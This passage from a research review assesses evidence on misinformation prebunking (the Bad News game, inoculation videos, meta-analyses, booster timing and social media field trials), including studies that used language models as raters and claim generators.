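The larger experiments had mixed results. In the first evaluation of the game, with about 14,200 players, the gain in discrimination was 0.17, but the two true tweets reported such familiar news that players trusted them almost completely from the start. Among the 1,216 players in the later study, the gain was 0.02. In another experiment, with 2,558 people, some only played the game and others did feedback exercises afterwards. Among those who only played, discrimination fell slightly (−0.05, not significant) and suspicion rose by 0.35. With feedback, discrimination improved slightly (0.06) and suspicion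 rose by only 0.16. One reason may be that *Bad News* gives players a lot of practice with misinformation and hardly any with sound news, whereas feedback can correct mistakes about both.

Seabrooke and colleagues are too quick to dismiss another positive result. In a Swedish study of 516 school students, the average area rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played the game. Seabrooke and colleagues call this effect negligible, at d = 0.06. But scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.87 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.34, so a rise of 0.04 means d is at least about 0.1. It is probably larger, since real scores are rarely that spread out. However, the study had no control group, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

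### Two large analyses with opposite conclusions

Simchon and colleagues, who include some of the leading proponents of inoculation, responded to the critics by analysing 33 experiments with signal detection theory, so the objection to difference scores does not apply. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information, and neither made them more inclined to call everything unreliable.

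Their hierarchical model also helps with short tests. Someone who sees two true posts and accepts both has a success rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite if calculated in the ordinary way. A hierarchical model estimates all the participants and experiments together and pulls extreme scores towards the typical score. This makes it better than separate tests of each experiment at detecting a small effect that recurs across many of them.

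A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, combines 30 experiments and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once by linking them through their control groups. The treatments include inoculation, media literacy training, accuracy prompts and payment for correct answers. Inoculation changed discrimination (d′) by 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.127 to 0.144. It also made people more inclined to reject headlines, shifting the criterion (c) by 0.104 (0.008 to 0.212). Someone who previously caught 70% of false headlines and wrongly rejected 30% of true ones would, after a shift of that size, catch about 73% and wrongly reject about 34%. Payment was the only treatment that clearly improved discrimination (0.199).

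Few of the 30,530 people in the preprint's stated sample were inoculated. That total comes from an extended analysis that adds pre-tests and later follow-ups. The main analysis has 19,260 participants, and only 729 of them were inoculated, so the interval for the effect of inoculation is wide. It includes both a gain that would take someone from 70% correct to about 72% and a loss of similar size.

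Another problem is that the preprint converted every rating to "true" or "false", which is impossible for the midpoint of a 7-point scale. It recoded midpoint answers as missing and excluded the people who gave them, which removed 27.68% of participants overall. People who choose the midpoint are presumably the least certain, and training might help them most. A further analysis avoided the problem by using only scales with an even number of points, but none of its participants had received inoculation.

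| | Training | People or studies | Discrimination | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* | 5 studies | No gain with comparable items | Increased |
| Simchon and colleagues | Games and videos | 33 experiments, 37,025 people | Improved | No increase |
| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* | Inoculation, compared alongside other prebunking | 729 inoculated people in the main analysis | No detectable gain | Increased |

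The two large analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A small gain could show up clearly among 37,025 people but go undetected among 729. The types of training also differ, and the critics' reanalysis of the games did not cover videos. The results for suspicion still conflict, because the preprint found an increase even with its small sample, while Simchon and colleagues found none.

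The test items may explain part of that. Participants in the video studies judged whether invented posts used a manipulation technique, while those in many other studies judged whether real headlines were true. Viewers who have learned about false dichotomies have a good reason to rate a neutral post as sound, since it contains none, but the lesson gives them no similar reason to trust a headline that is strange and true.

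### Thirty-three experiments from one group

Stafford's main doubt about the reply is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, so they may share a flaw. Averaging 33 experiments of equal size makes their random errors almost six times smaller (the square root of 33 is 5.7), but it does not reduce an error they all share. Stafford suggests that the test items could be unrealistic. If the misinformation in them has obvious signs that real misinformation lacks, people can learn to spot it without becoming much better at judging the news. He has no evidence of such a flaw, and the new analysis made him more inclined to think that inoculation works.

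The group's involvement can't fully explain the positive results, because the critics found no gain in several of the group's own experiments. The main critical papers also come from a single university, since the reanalysis, the critique of difference scores and the Indian replication were all produced at Southampton. Among the *Bad News* experiments by other teams, one with 353 Canadian students found more suspicion but no better discrimination, and the original Indian study found a large gain that Seabrooke and colleagues could not reproduce. These results are weaker than the developers' own, but they concern only one game.

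There is better evidence that the result depends on which posts players are tested on. In a 2021 experiment by the game's developers with 480 players, suspicion rose by 0.39 on one set of posts and by 0.07, which was not significant, on another. In an experiment the following year with 968 players, it rose by 0.19 on one set and fell slightly on the other. The training was the same in each case, so a researcher who used only one set could have concluded that it raised suspicion or that it didn't, depending on the set.

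The developers have made a similar point about a result that went against them. In an experiment by Maertens et al. (2020), the average reliability rating of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 among 58 people who had played *Bad News*. Maertens et al. called this measure unreliable because it used so few items, and mentioned another study in which ratings of real news rose. The objection to using so few items is fair, but it applies equally to reassuring results from short tests.

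Results based on a handful of headlines that researchers choose themselves may not hold for other headlines. In *Does protection come at a cost?*, Spiridonova, Stavrova and van Beest (2025) therefore drew headlines at random from a collection of real-world news, both true and fake. This gives them better grounds for applying their results to the whole collection, though not to news of every kind.

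Inoculated people rated the fake headlines as less accurate than before, but not the true ones. They also did not become more cynical. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that inoculation only raises suspicion. But people did not find the fake headlines less trustworthy, and the researchers concluded that inoculation may be less effective than others had assumed.

A further study by Spiridonova and colleagues may explain why. It found that inoculation worked better on headlines that used more manipulation strategies. Posts that researchers write to illustrate a technique are therefore especially easy for trained people to spot, so tests made up of them will tend to exaggerate how much the training helps with ordinary fake news. Stafford's worry about unrealistic items seems justified to that extent, though it concerns the size of the benefit more than whether there is one.

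*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* includes an exploratory analysis added because of the dispute over suspicion. People who had received an inoculation focused on accuracy were slightly better at identifying false statements against climate action (0.11), the kind of falsehood the study was mainly about. They did not get better at identifying false statements in favour of action. Their judgements of true statements, whether for or against action, did not change by a meaningful amount.

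### How large is the improvement?

The best-known earlier estimate comes from *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Across 12 comparisons, inoculation improved people's discernment of credible information by 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.28), which would put the average trained person ahead of about 58% of untrained people. Chance would account for only about a third of the variation between the results, so the benefit probably differs a good deal from one kind of training or test to another.

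This estimate has also been criticised. In 2025 the journal published *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. It also published a correction by Lu and colleagues, who had originally stated that they included only randomised trials. The corrected criteria allow quasi-experiments, in which researchers do not assign people to groups at random, and Lu and colleagues report that removing the one such study gave comparable results. The correction does not resolve the objection to difference scores, which could have inflated the estimate if the original studies relied on them. Seabrooke and colleagues add that, in the studies covered by both meta-analyses, Lu and colleagues also appear to have found mostly lower trust in real news after training.

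*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, more than twice as many as Simchon and colleagues did. Its two outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it. Both would improve if people simply became suspicious of everything, so even this larger sample cannot settle the dispute.

The evidence suggests that the training improves judgement slightly. It is fairly strong for videos when people are tested soon after watching, on posts that clearly use the techniques they have just learned about. Simchon and colleagues found the improvement using a method that the critics recommend, and testing with randomly sampled real headlines suggests a smaller benefit. An improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable guess for the video tests, and the figure for ordinary news is probably lower.

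The evidence for *Bad News* on its own is weaker. The first evaluation and the original Indian study both show a gain in discrimination, but the first evaluation used true tweets that were too easy, and Seabrooke and colleagues could not reproduce the Indian result. The other large experiments with the game alone show small gains or none, and suspicion rose on at least some sets of items, so a version with feedback looks safer. It is also too early to promise, as Simchon and colleagues do, that training will not reduce trust in credible news. An independent team could test that by showing the videos to several thousand people, asking them to judge a large random sample of real headlines, and analysing the answers with signal detection theory.

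## Does spotting a technique help people judge what is true?

Manipulation and falsehood don't always occur together. A charity may use a frightening picture to raise money for a real famine, and the Associated Press's vaccination figure for Serbia was false but involved no manipulation. Training in manipulation techniques can improve people's judgement of truth only if false claims use those techniques more often than true ones do, and how much it can help depends largely on the size of that difference.

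### How much a technique reveals

A technique is evidence that a claim is false only to the extent that false claims use it more than true ones do. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the share of false claims that use the technique by the share of true claims that use it:

likelihood ratio = P(technique | false) ÷ P(technique | true)

To find how much a technique indicates that a claim is false, divide the share of false claims that use it by the share of true claims that use it. Multiplying the odds that a claim is false by this ratio gives the new odds for someone who has noticed the technique. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so noticing the technique doesn't help people judge whether the claim is true.

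*PCoT* (2025), a paper on detecting disinformation with language models, provides some realistic numbers. On average, five models found at least one persuasion technique in 92% of disinformation texts and in 72% of credible ones, which gives a ratio of about 1.28. Suppose that a reader sees 1,000 such texts, of which 100 are false:

| | False | Credible | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one technique | 92 | 648 | 12.4% |
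| No technique | 8 | 252 | 3.1% |
| All texts | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

Finding a technique should raise the reader's estimate that a text is false from 10% to about 12%. Finding none is more informative, because it lowers the estimate to 3%. A reader who rejected every text containing a technique would catch 92 of the 100 false texts but also reject 648 credible ones. So people could learn to spot techniques perfectly and still end up much too suspicious if they treat each technique as proof that a text is false.

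Some techniques may be better clues to falsehood than the presence of any technique. A technique that appeared in 10% of false texts and 1% of credible ones would be ten times as common in false texts. But it would be absent from 90% of false texts, so a reader would need to know many such techniques to catch most of them.

Without training, people's reactions to persuasion techniques do little to help them judge what is true. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) showed 5,121 people in five EU countries eight statements about climate change, half of them true. Five of the eight contained one of seven techniques, all of which the researchers had detected in both mainstream and misinforming sources. On a 6-point scale, the techniques lowered agreement with true claims by 0.15 points and had no significant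 effect on agreement with false ones (−0.04). Name-calling lowered agreement with true claims the most, by 0.35 points. Appeals to authority and black-and-white arguments made people agree slightly more with false claims.

Clumsy writing might explain part of the drop, because statements with a technique averaged 65 words, compared with 42 for the others, and people found them harder to understand. But the drop remained after Bruns and colleagues controlled for that difficulty. The results suggest that a lesson on name-calling would warn people about something they already dislike. A lesson on appeals to authority would cover a technique that does make falsehoods more convincing, but the lesson is riskier because citing climate scientists is also a sensible way to support a true claim about the climate.

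### Emotional headlines and the accuracy prompt

Most tests of the inoculation videos used invented posts, many of which made no claim that could be true or false. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies, with 7,286 online participants, that instead used headlines based on real true and false news and varied whether they were emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people identify it, as in earlier research, but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

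The design of the studies may explain much of this. If emotional manipulation is as common in the true headlines as in the false ones, its likelihood ratio is 1, and even people who recognise it perfectly cannot use it to tell which headlines are true. The video might work a little better in ordinary life, if false news is more emotional than true news there. Still, the studies show that learning to recognise a technique does not by itself make people better at judging facts.

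People got better at telling true headlines from false ones when Pennycook and colleagues combined the video with an accuracy prompt, but neither worked alone. The improvement came from people believing more of the true headlines. If manipulation was equally common in true and false headlines, people cannot have improved by treating it as a sign of falsehood.

Researchers originally developed accuracy prompts to change what people share. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 of their group's experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants, and found that the prompts improved the quality of the news people shared. In the interview *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook explains that people deciding whether to share something tend to think about whether it is important or will make them look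 good. They care about truth but are not thinking about it at that moment. The prompt reminds them to consider it but gives them no new information, so it can only help people who already know something relevant and aren't using it.

The combination may work because the video leaves people asking whether a headline is manipulative, and the prompt brings them back to whether it is true. Someone who notices emotional language in a true headline can then set it aside and consider the claim. People also have plenty of room to improve at accepting true news, since they are generally worse at that than at rejecting false news. But this doesn't explain why the prompt needed the video. Perhaps the video made people read more carefully and the prompt directed that care to whether the headline was true, though this is a guess.

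### A briefing based on 214,646 fact-checked claims

The games and videos teach techniques that researchers selected. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, instead tried to find out which ones misinformation uses most. They collected 214,646 claims in 51 languages that 236 organisations had fact-checked between January 2019 and April 2024. The language model GPT-4o listed up to five persuasive tactics for each claim, and two researchers sorted the resulting 28,000 or so labels into 48 strategies and then into 13 groups. (These "persuasion strategies" include some that are not always manipulative, such as citing an authority.)

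Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, appeals to fear in 30% and conspiracy theories in 5.5%. Conspiracy theories occurred with appeals to fear and with fabricated information more often than expected by chance, and this held in all 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims.

These percentages give only the numerator of a likelihood ratio, which is how often false claims use each strategy. Fact-checkers had rated 76.3% of the claims false and only 4.3% true, so the 65% figure for authority shows that false claims often cite an authority, but not that they do so more often than true claims. Some of the strategies are also hard to recognise without knowing the facts. Cherry-picking, for example, leaves out contrary data, and readers who don't know about those data can't notice that they are missing.

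Guo and colleagues then wrote a briefing that explained the 13 groups, how common each one was and which ones tended to occur together. Recipients also practised on three claims with feedback. The full version added a reminder that a strategy shows how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true. In July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to five conditions, including one with an accuracy prompt and one with no briefing. Each person rated how believable they found seven true and 13 false claims, from 1 to 7. The claims concerned events such as the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, and GPT-4o wrote all the false ones.

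The table shows people's discernment and the area under the ROC curve. It also includes results for GPT-4o-mini, a language model that rated a larger set of the same kind of claims.

| Briefing | People: discernment | People: area | GPT-4o-mini: discernment | GPT-4o-mini: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy prompt | 2.17 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Reminder only | 1.96 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
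| Strategies only | 2.15 | 0.79 | 1.61 | 0.82 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.28 | 0.80 | 2.06 | 0.81 |

Discernment was 0.23 points higher with the full briefing than with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.12 to 0.58). The effect was 0.15 standard deviations, close to the small benefit that seems likely for the videos. Judging by the width of the interval, the trial had the usual 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain was about half a point or more, so it was too small to settle the matter. The improvement in the area under the curve was just significant (p = .047) after the researchers excluded three people who had entered through a leaked link, but not when those three were included (p = .20).

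More encouragingly, people who had just spent several minutes studying misinformation did not become noticeably more doubtful of true claims. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 standard deviations with the full briefing. Belief in false claims fell from 3.03 to 2.80.

### Why it might help with unfamiliar claims

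Participants also rated how familiar they were with each claim's topic. The full briefing improved discernment by 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics (0.03 to 0.80) and by 0.04 points on familiar ones (−0.43 to 0.50). The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and familiarity clearly affected how much difference the briefings made (p = .0004). On unfamiliar topics, discernment was also 0.35 points higher with the full briefing than with the accuracy prompt, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = .050).

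A likelihood ratio of 1.28 predicts this pattern, because a weak clue makes more difference to people who have little else to go on. Someone who thinks a claim is as likely to be false as true should raise their estimate that it is false from 50% to 56% after noticing a technique. Someone who already knows enough to be 95% sure that the claim is true should raise that estimate only from 5% to about 6%.

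It is less clear that people used the clue. Those with the full briefing named a taught strategy in only 4.1% of their explanations for ratings of false claims, compared with 1.3% for those without a briefing. They may have used the lesson without mentioning it, or the briefing may have made them read more carefully. The median session lasted 33 minutes with the full briefing and 26 minutes without one. More people dropped out of the two groups that learned the strategies (15%, compared with 8% in the others), so those who finished may have been more motivated. CRT scores made no difference to how much people gained.

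The choice of claims is a bigger problem. GPT-4o wrote all 240 false claims in the full set, 192 of them with instructions that listed the strategies or detailed how misinformation uses them. This guidance came from the same research that the briefing taught. The 40 true claims were mostly plain statements of fact, such as that the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum was "Rebuilding Trust". People saw a random sample of 80 claims from the full set. The strategies were therefore probably a much better guide to falsehood here than in ordinary news, where true stories also use fear and vivid detail. A better test would take both true and false claims from the same news feeds.

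### Larger gains for a language model

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gained far more than people did. Guo and colleagues had it answer as 50 simulated American adults, with profiles taken from real survey responses. The full briefing improved its discernment by 1.29 points, from 0.77 to 2.06, but this only brought it to about where people had started, since they scored 2.05 with no briefing. The model's training data ended in October 2023, before the events in the claims, whereas people had lived through them. The model also gained slightly more on claims it reported having no factual basis to judge (1.38 points) than on claims where it reported general knowledge of the topic (1.19).

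The reminder increased the model's discernment from 1.61 to 2.06 in the table, but the area under the curve was practically the same with and without it. The model had moved its ratings further apart without getting better at ranking true claims above false ones. Higham and colleagues described this weakness of difference scores.

The reminder had a large effect on a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims that it reported having no factual basis to judge, learning the strategies without the reminder halved its discernment, from 0.88 to 0.44. Its belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its belief in false ones did not change. With the reminder, discernment rose to 1.96, and the area under the curve rose from 0.60 to 0.81. Without the reminder not to do so, Gemini seems to have treated persuasive wording as a sign of falsehood.

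In people, adding the reminder to the strategies made no significant difference (0.12 points). The evidence for including it therefore comes from one of the two models and from the similar result with the accuracy prompt in the studies by Pennycook and colleagues. This evidence is weak, but a reminder takes only a sentence or two and there is little sign that it does harm.

The same knowledge could help someone write more convincing falsehoods. To test this, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 2,000 false claims with different amounts of guidance, then had 100 simulated people rate how believable they were. The average rating rose from 2.68 with no guidance to 2.94 when GPT-4o knew which strategies tend to occur together. Real claims about the same events that fact-checkers had examined scored 3.13. Giving the simulated readers the full briefing more than cancelled the gain from guidance.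 Briefed readers rated the most believable group of generated claims 0.32 points below the 2.68 that unbriefed readers had given the unguided claims.

This test contained only false claims, so lower ratings could reflect general suspicion. The earlier experiment makes that less likely for GPT-4o-mini, whose belief in true claims rose with the full briefing. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4o had no instructions to fool a briefed reader. A propagandist who knew about the briefing could write plainly and leave the techniques out. If enough propagandists did so, the likelihood ratio would fall towards 1, and the briefing would stop helping readers or even mislead them.

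### Choosing better headlines without resisting the article

Knowing a technique may help people choose what to read. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 3,007 Americans. Half read a text about fake experts, which used the tobacco industry as its main example and included short passages on climate change and genetically modified food. The other half read about an airline. Everyone then saw four headlines on each topic, two citing reliable experts and two citing people such as "science majors" or a farmer, and chose one to read.

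The share who chose a reliable headline rose from 63.6% to 73.4% on climate change and from 57.3% to 61.3% on genetically modified food. People did not generally find the reliable headlines more attractive or more accurate, so the rise came almost entirely from avoiding the unreliable ones. Inoculated people rated one reliable headline as slightly less accurate (by 0.05 on a 4-point scale) and were less likely to want to read it. That headline reported that 90 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine had said that genetically modified foods were consistently found to be safe.

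Chun and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken the laureates for fake experts. If so, the readers had a fair reason to give the laureates' opinion less weight, since a prize in physics does not make someone an expert on crops. But the claim was true. To judge it correctly, readers needed to know what specialists in food safety think, which the text also included.

Participants later read an article containing misinformation about either climate change or modified food. Among people without the inoculation, the article reduced the accuracy of beliefs about its topic by 0.087 points for climate change and 0.115 for modified food on a 4-point scale. Among the inoculated, the drops were 0.054 and 0.064. The article still clearly made their beliefs less accurate, even though 93% of them could identify the fake-expert tactic at the end of the study. This fits Fransen and colleagues' distinction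 between recognition and resistance, which may also matter in conversations with persuasive AI.

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant for either topic, and Chun and colleagues conclude that inoculation failed to offset the harm. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the drops were about 40% smaller among inoculated people, and the 95% intervals, calculated from the reported standard errors, include both no protection and complete protection. The study provides good evidence that the lesson helped people choose what to read, but it doesn't establish how much the lesson protected them once they had read something misleading.

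### When technique knowledge can replace subject knowledge

Relying on techniques is easiest to justify when a reader knows little about a subject and cannot look anything up. Even then, the technique has to be one that the reader can see without knowing the facts. Someone with no training in biology can notice that a headline about food safety cites a farmer, but cannot tell from the wording that a summary of drug trials has left out the ones that failed. Spotting a technique also doesn't help if it is just as common in the true claims a reader sees as in the false ones.

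When these conditions hold, spotting a technique is a reason to check a claim or trust it slightly less, but it is seldom enough to reject the claim. Readers who know the subject need such clues less, and may be misled by them when a true claim comes with bad arguments. Knowing the techniques also doesn't help readers detect a false number in a plain, calm sentence.

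## How long does the training last, and does it work outside the laboratory?

Nearly all the results so far come from tests taken within minutes of the training. The main evidence on later effects is in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, in which Rakoen Maertens and seven co-authors report five experiments with 11,759 Americans. They tested the effects of a text, a game and a video, in some cases a month after the training.

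The issue-based text described the scientific consensus on climate change and prepared people for a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. Immediately or up to a month later, people read about the petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate (the correct answer is 97%). Without the text, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had just read the text, the average rose from 85% to 92%.

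The game was *Bad News*, and its players rated the reliability of misleading posts. The video was a 30-second version of the one on emotional language, and its viewers rated how manipulative they found both manipulative and neutral posts. Some people also got a booster after eight or nine days. The table shows the differences from the control groups in standard deviations (d). The video figures come from the fifth experiment.

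| Training | Straight after | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Emotional-language video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days, but only about a quarter of the remainder in the next three weeks. If the effect had kept halving every eight days, it would have been about 0.07 at 29 days. Ordinary forgetting follows a similar curve, steep at first and then much flatter. These results show no sign that resistance grows over the first few days, which McGuire had thought possible.

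*Bad News* lost about two-thirds of its effect in nine days. It is unclear whether any effect remained, because dropouts reduced the average group to 135 people instead of the planned 220. The 95% interval at nine days runs from −0.01 to 0.50, which includes both no effect and quite a useful one. Participants rated only misleading posts, so even the large initial effect could partly be greater suspicion of posts in general.

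Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the co-authors, said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the effects were "nearly the same for videos, games, and text-based material". That is roughly true of the text and the video after 29 days, but not of the game or of the results straight after training. The formats are also hard to compare because the tests differed. Readers of the text had learned about the consensus they were later asked to estimate, while players and viewers had to apply a general lesson to new posts. In 2021, Basol and others compared a text and a game that both taught manipulation techniques, and the text's effect wore off faster. The text may therefore have done well here more because of its narrow subject than because of its format.

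### Taking a test makes the training last longer

Maertens and his co-authors write in their abstract that the video's effect can last a month, but in their discussion they write that it lost significance within two weeks without a booster. When people took the tests probably explains this apparent conflict.

In the third experiment, each person took one test, either straight after the video or about two weeks later. The fourth used the same basic method with a larger sample and follow-ups after 4, 10 and 30 days. In the fifth, everyone judged ten posts straight after the video and again after 29 days. The statement about two weeks cannot refer to the fifth experiment, because nobody was tested at that point and there was still an effect of 0.23 after 29 days. That effect was measured in people who had already practised the lesson on the first ten posts, and the researchers count such a test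 as a kind of booster.

Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*. In their first experiment, with 503 people, only some viewers of an inoculation video rated social media posts straight afterwards. Two days later, those viewers were still better at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones than the control group, who had never seen the video (d = 0.42), but viewers who had not taken the first test were no better than the control group (d = 0.01). A second experiment, with 673 people, found much the same for a game, along with evidence that the test strengthened people's memory of the lesson.

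*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) reports an older result that fits this pattern, from three experiments with *Bad News*. In the first, with 151 people who took tests at regular intervals, the effect stayed stable for at least three months. In the second, with 194 people and no regular testing, the effect was no longer significant after two months. The third ruled out the simplest explanation, that people had just memorised their answers to particular headlines.

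Capewell and colleagues conclude that the effect lasts only if people actively rehearse the lesson. That looks close to right for technique training, but it is too strong as a general rule, because readers of the climate text took only one test after their training and still showed an effect 29 days later.

When an experiment tests people straight after a video and again a month later, the first test serves as practice, so the later test measures the effect of both. Someone who sees the same video as an advertisement gets no practice, so the two-day result is the better guide for them.

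### What boosters do, and why warnings alone failed

Maertens and his co-authors propose a memory-motivation model of resistance, whereas inoculation theory traditionally explains resistance through threat. In their model, motivation helps mainly by making people learn the lesson better, and the protection lasts about as long as they remember it. A booster should work if it refreshes the memory.

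They tested this in the fifth experiment with three different boosters, which people watched nine days after the original video. The first repeated the original video. The second, a threat booster, used emotional music and warned of manipulative content online but did not explain how the manipulation works. The third, a memory booster, explained emotional language again without the music or the warnings. Only the memory booster made a noticeable difference. After 29 days, discernment had improved by 0.44 with the memory booster, compared with 0.25 with the repeat, 0.26 with the threat booster and 0.23 for people who had seen the original video but no booster.

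The researchers describe the memory booster as retaining 100% of the original effect, but the later effect of 0.44 is about 50% larger than the 0.30 measured on the first day. The increase may be partly luck, but a second explanation and two rounds of practice could well teach people more than one short video did.

The threat booster failed, but it also did not make people more motivated to resist misinformation: its effect on their stated motivation was 0.02. The experiment therefore did not test whether more motivated people would have kept their skills for longer. In the published *Peer Review File*, the inoculation researcher John Banas doubted that a threat-only booster would work, because threat is supposed to make people engage with a defence and this video gave them none. The authors agreed and added the point to the paper.

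There is good reason to think memory matters, but the evidence that it is the main mechanism is weaker than the paper suggests. Watching the original video twice improved recall of the lesson by 0.33, slightly more than the memory booster did (0.27), yet it barely helped discernment. Reading the climate text a second time improved recall by 0.74, but the 0.19 gain in the outcome was not statistically significant. The *Bad News* booster, a five-minute version in which players reviewed three techniques of their choice, improved recall by 0.54 but had no significant effect on the ratings. All four boosters that repeated some of the lesson improved memory, but only one clearly improved the outcome.

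The main support for the model comes from statistical analyses in which recall accounts for much of the training's effect. But the recall test covered the contents of the training, such as which example the video used. People in the control group had never seen the video, so a low recall score partly shows that someone was untrained.

Research on corrections has also found a strong link between memory and lasting effects. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, studied why people who accept a correction often drift back to the false belief. Memory explained 66% of the variation in that drift after a month. However, remembering that a particular claim is false is simpler than remembering how to spot a manipulation technique and noticing when to do so.

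### How often would people need retraining?

Someone who wanted to keep a group trained could start with a short lesson and have them judge examples immediately. A longer lesson has no obvious advantage, since the 30-second video did as well as the full version of nearly two minutes. The steep early losses suggest giving a refresher after about a week, and the memory booster results suggest that it should explain the technique again instead of repeating warnings. People on that schedule were still doing well 20 days after the refresher.

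There is little evidence on how long the effects last beyond a month. A short monthly practice test is a reasonable guess at how to maintain them, because *Bad News* players who took regular tests kept their gains for three months. The consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues also puts the duration at three months or more with boosters, and at least a week without them. The one-week figure looks optimistic for technique training without a test, because the effect of one video had vanished after two days.

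Maertens and his co-authors argue in the *Peer Review File* that more than five boosters would very likely make the effects last many months, but they have not tested this. They were replying to a reviewer who thought it unfair to call the training "inoculation" when some of its effects are small after 30 days, since people might think that real vaccines wear off as quickly. The reviewer also objected to the phrase "long-term", and Maertens's team answered that memory researchers use it for anything longer than a few seconds. They kept both terms but added a caution that the training protects people less than a vaccine does and wears off sooner.

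The schedule would take only a few minutes of each employee's time per month. It is much harder to arrange for the public, because people would have to see the lesson repeatedly and practise it each time.

### Advertisements on YouTube

Jigsaw has run prebunking videos as advertisements, including a campaign in Germany with over 42 million views. The first field experiment, which Roozenbeek and colleagues published with their 2022 laboratory studies, used YouTube advertisements in the United States. Within 24 hours of being sent an inoculation video, people saw a quiz question on identifying a manipulation technique, as did a control group.

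Across 22,632 responses, the difference was h = 0.09, just below the threshold of 0.10 that the researchers had set. Cohen's h measures the difference between two percentages, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. If about half the control group answered correctly, an h of 0.09 means the video led about 4.5 more people in every hundred to answer correctly.

In Popular Science's *These psychologists found a better way to teach people to spot misinformation*, Roozenbeek called this "a large and robust effect" given the obstacles. Viewers could not skip the video, but they could mute it or switch tabs, and other advertisements and videos competed for their attention. The effect is robust in that chance could hardly explain it with so many responses, but it is not large. The same videos had improved recognition by 0.28 to 0.68 in the laboratory.

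These obstacles give reason to expect better results where people pay attention. An employer can make sure that staff watch a video, so the laboratory figures are a fairer guide to what they would learn. A government or platform that buys advertisements has to accept that viewers may not pay attention, so the small figure is the relevant one.

### A five-month effect on Instagram?

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), a newer field study, reports a much larger effect that did not fade. The training was a 19-second Instagram advertisement for users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. It warned them about emotional manipulation and showed an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, users were asked in a poll to identify the manipulation in another headline by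 choosing one of two answers.

In the treated group, 59.6% chose correctly, compared with 38.2% of the control group, a gap of 21 percentage points based on 403 answers from each group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, a gap of 22 points, though the answers probably came from different people.

There are good reasons to doubt that the advertisement caused all of this. Instagram does not allow researchers to assign people to groups entirely at random, and the treated group included only users who had watched at least half of the video. The researchers acknowledge that such people may be more motivated. They consider the bias in who answered the poll to be the same in both groups, but the difference in response rates suggests otherwise. They had to target 188,137 people in the control group to get 403 answers, and only 45,285 in the treated group, so treated users were about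 four times as likely to respond.

The advertisement may have made people more interested in the poll, or the treated group may have included more people who engage with such content anyway. The second possibility would also explain why treated users were about three times as likely to click a link to learn more (0.31% compared with 0.11%).

It would also explain why the effect did not decay. Memories of a 19-second video should fade over five months, especially without practice, but a difference between two kinds of people need not fade. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a lesson on a single technique is easier to remember. That is plausible, but the video that Capewell and colleagues tested was also short, and its effect was gone after two days when participants had not taken an immediate test.

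The poll is another weakness. Someone guessing between two answers would be right half the time, but only 38% of the control group answered correctly, so something about the headline or the wrong answer must have attracted people to that answer. With only one question, nobody can tell whether the treated users had learned to recognise emotional manipulation or had become less drawn to that particular wrong answer.

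Showing the video in the study cost $8.25 per thousand impressions, or $825 per 100,000. At that price, repeated showings are affordable, and a fully randomised test would be well worth running on a platform that allows one.

### From answering a question to noticing a trick

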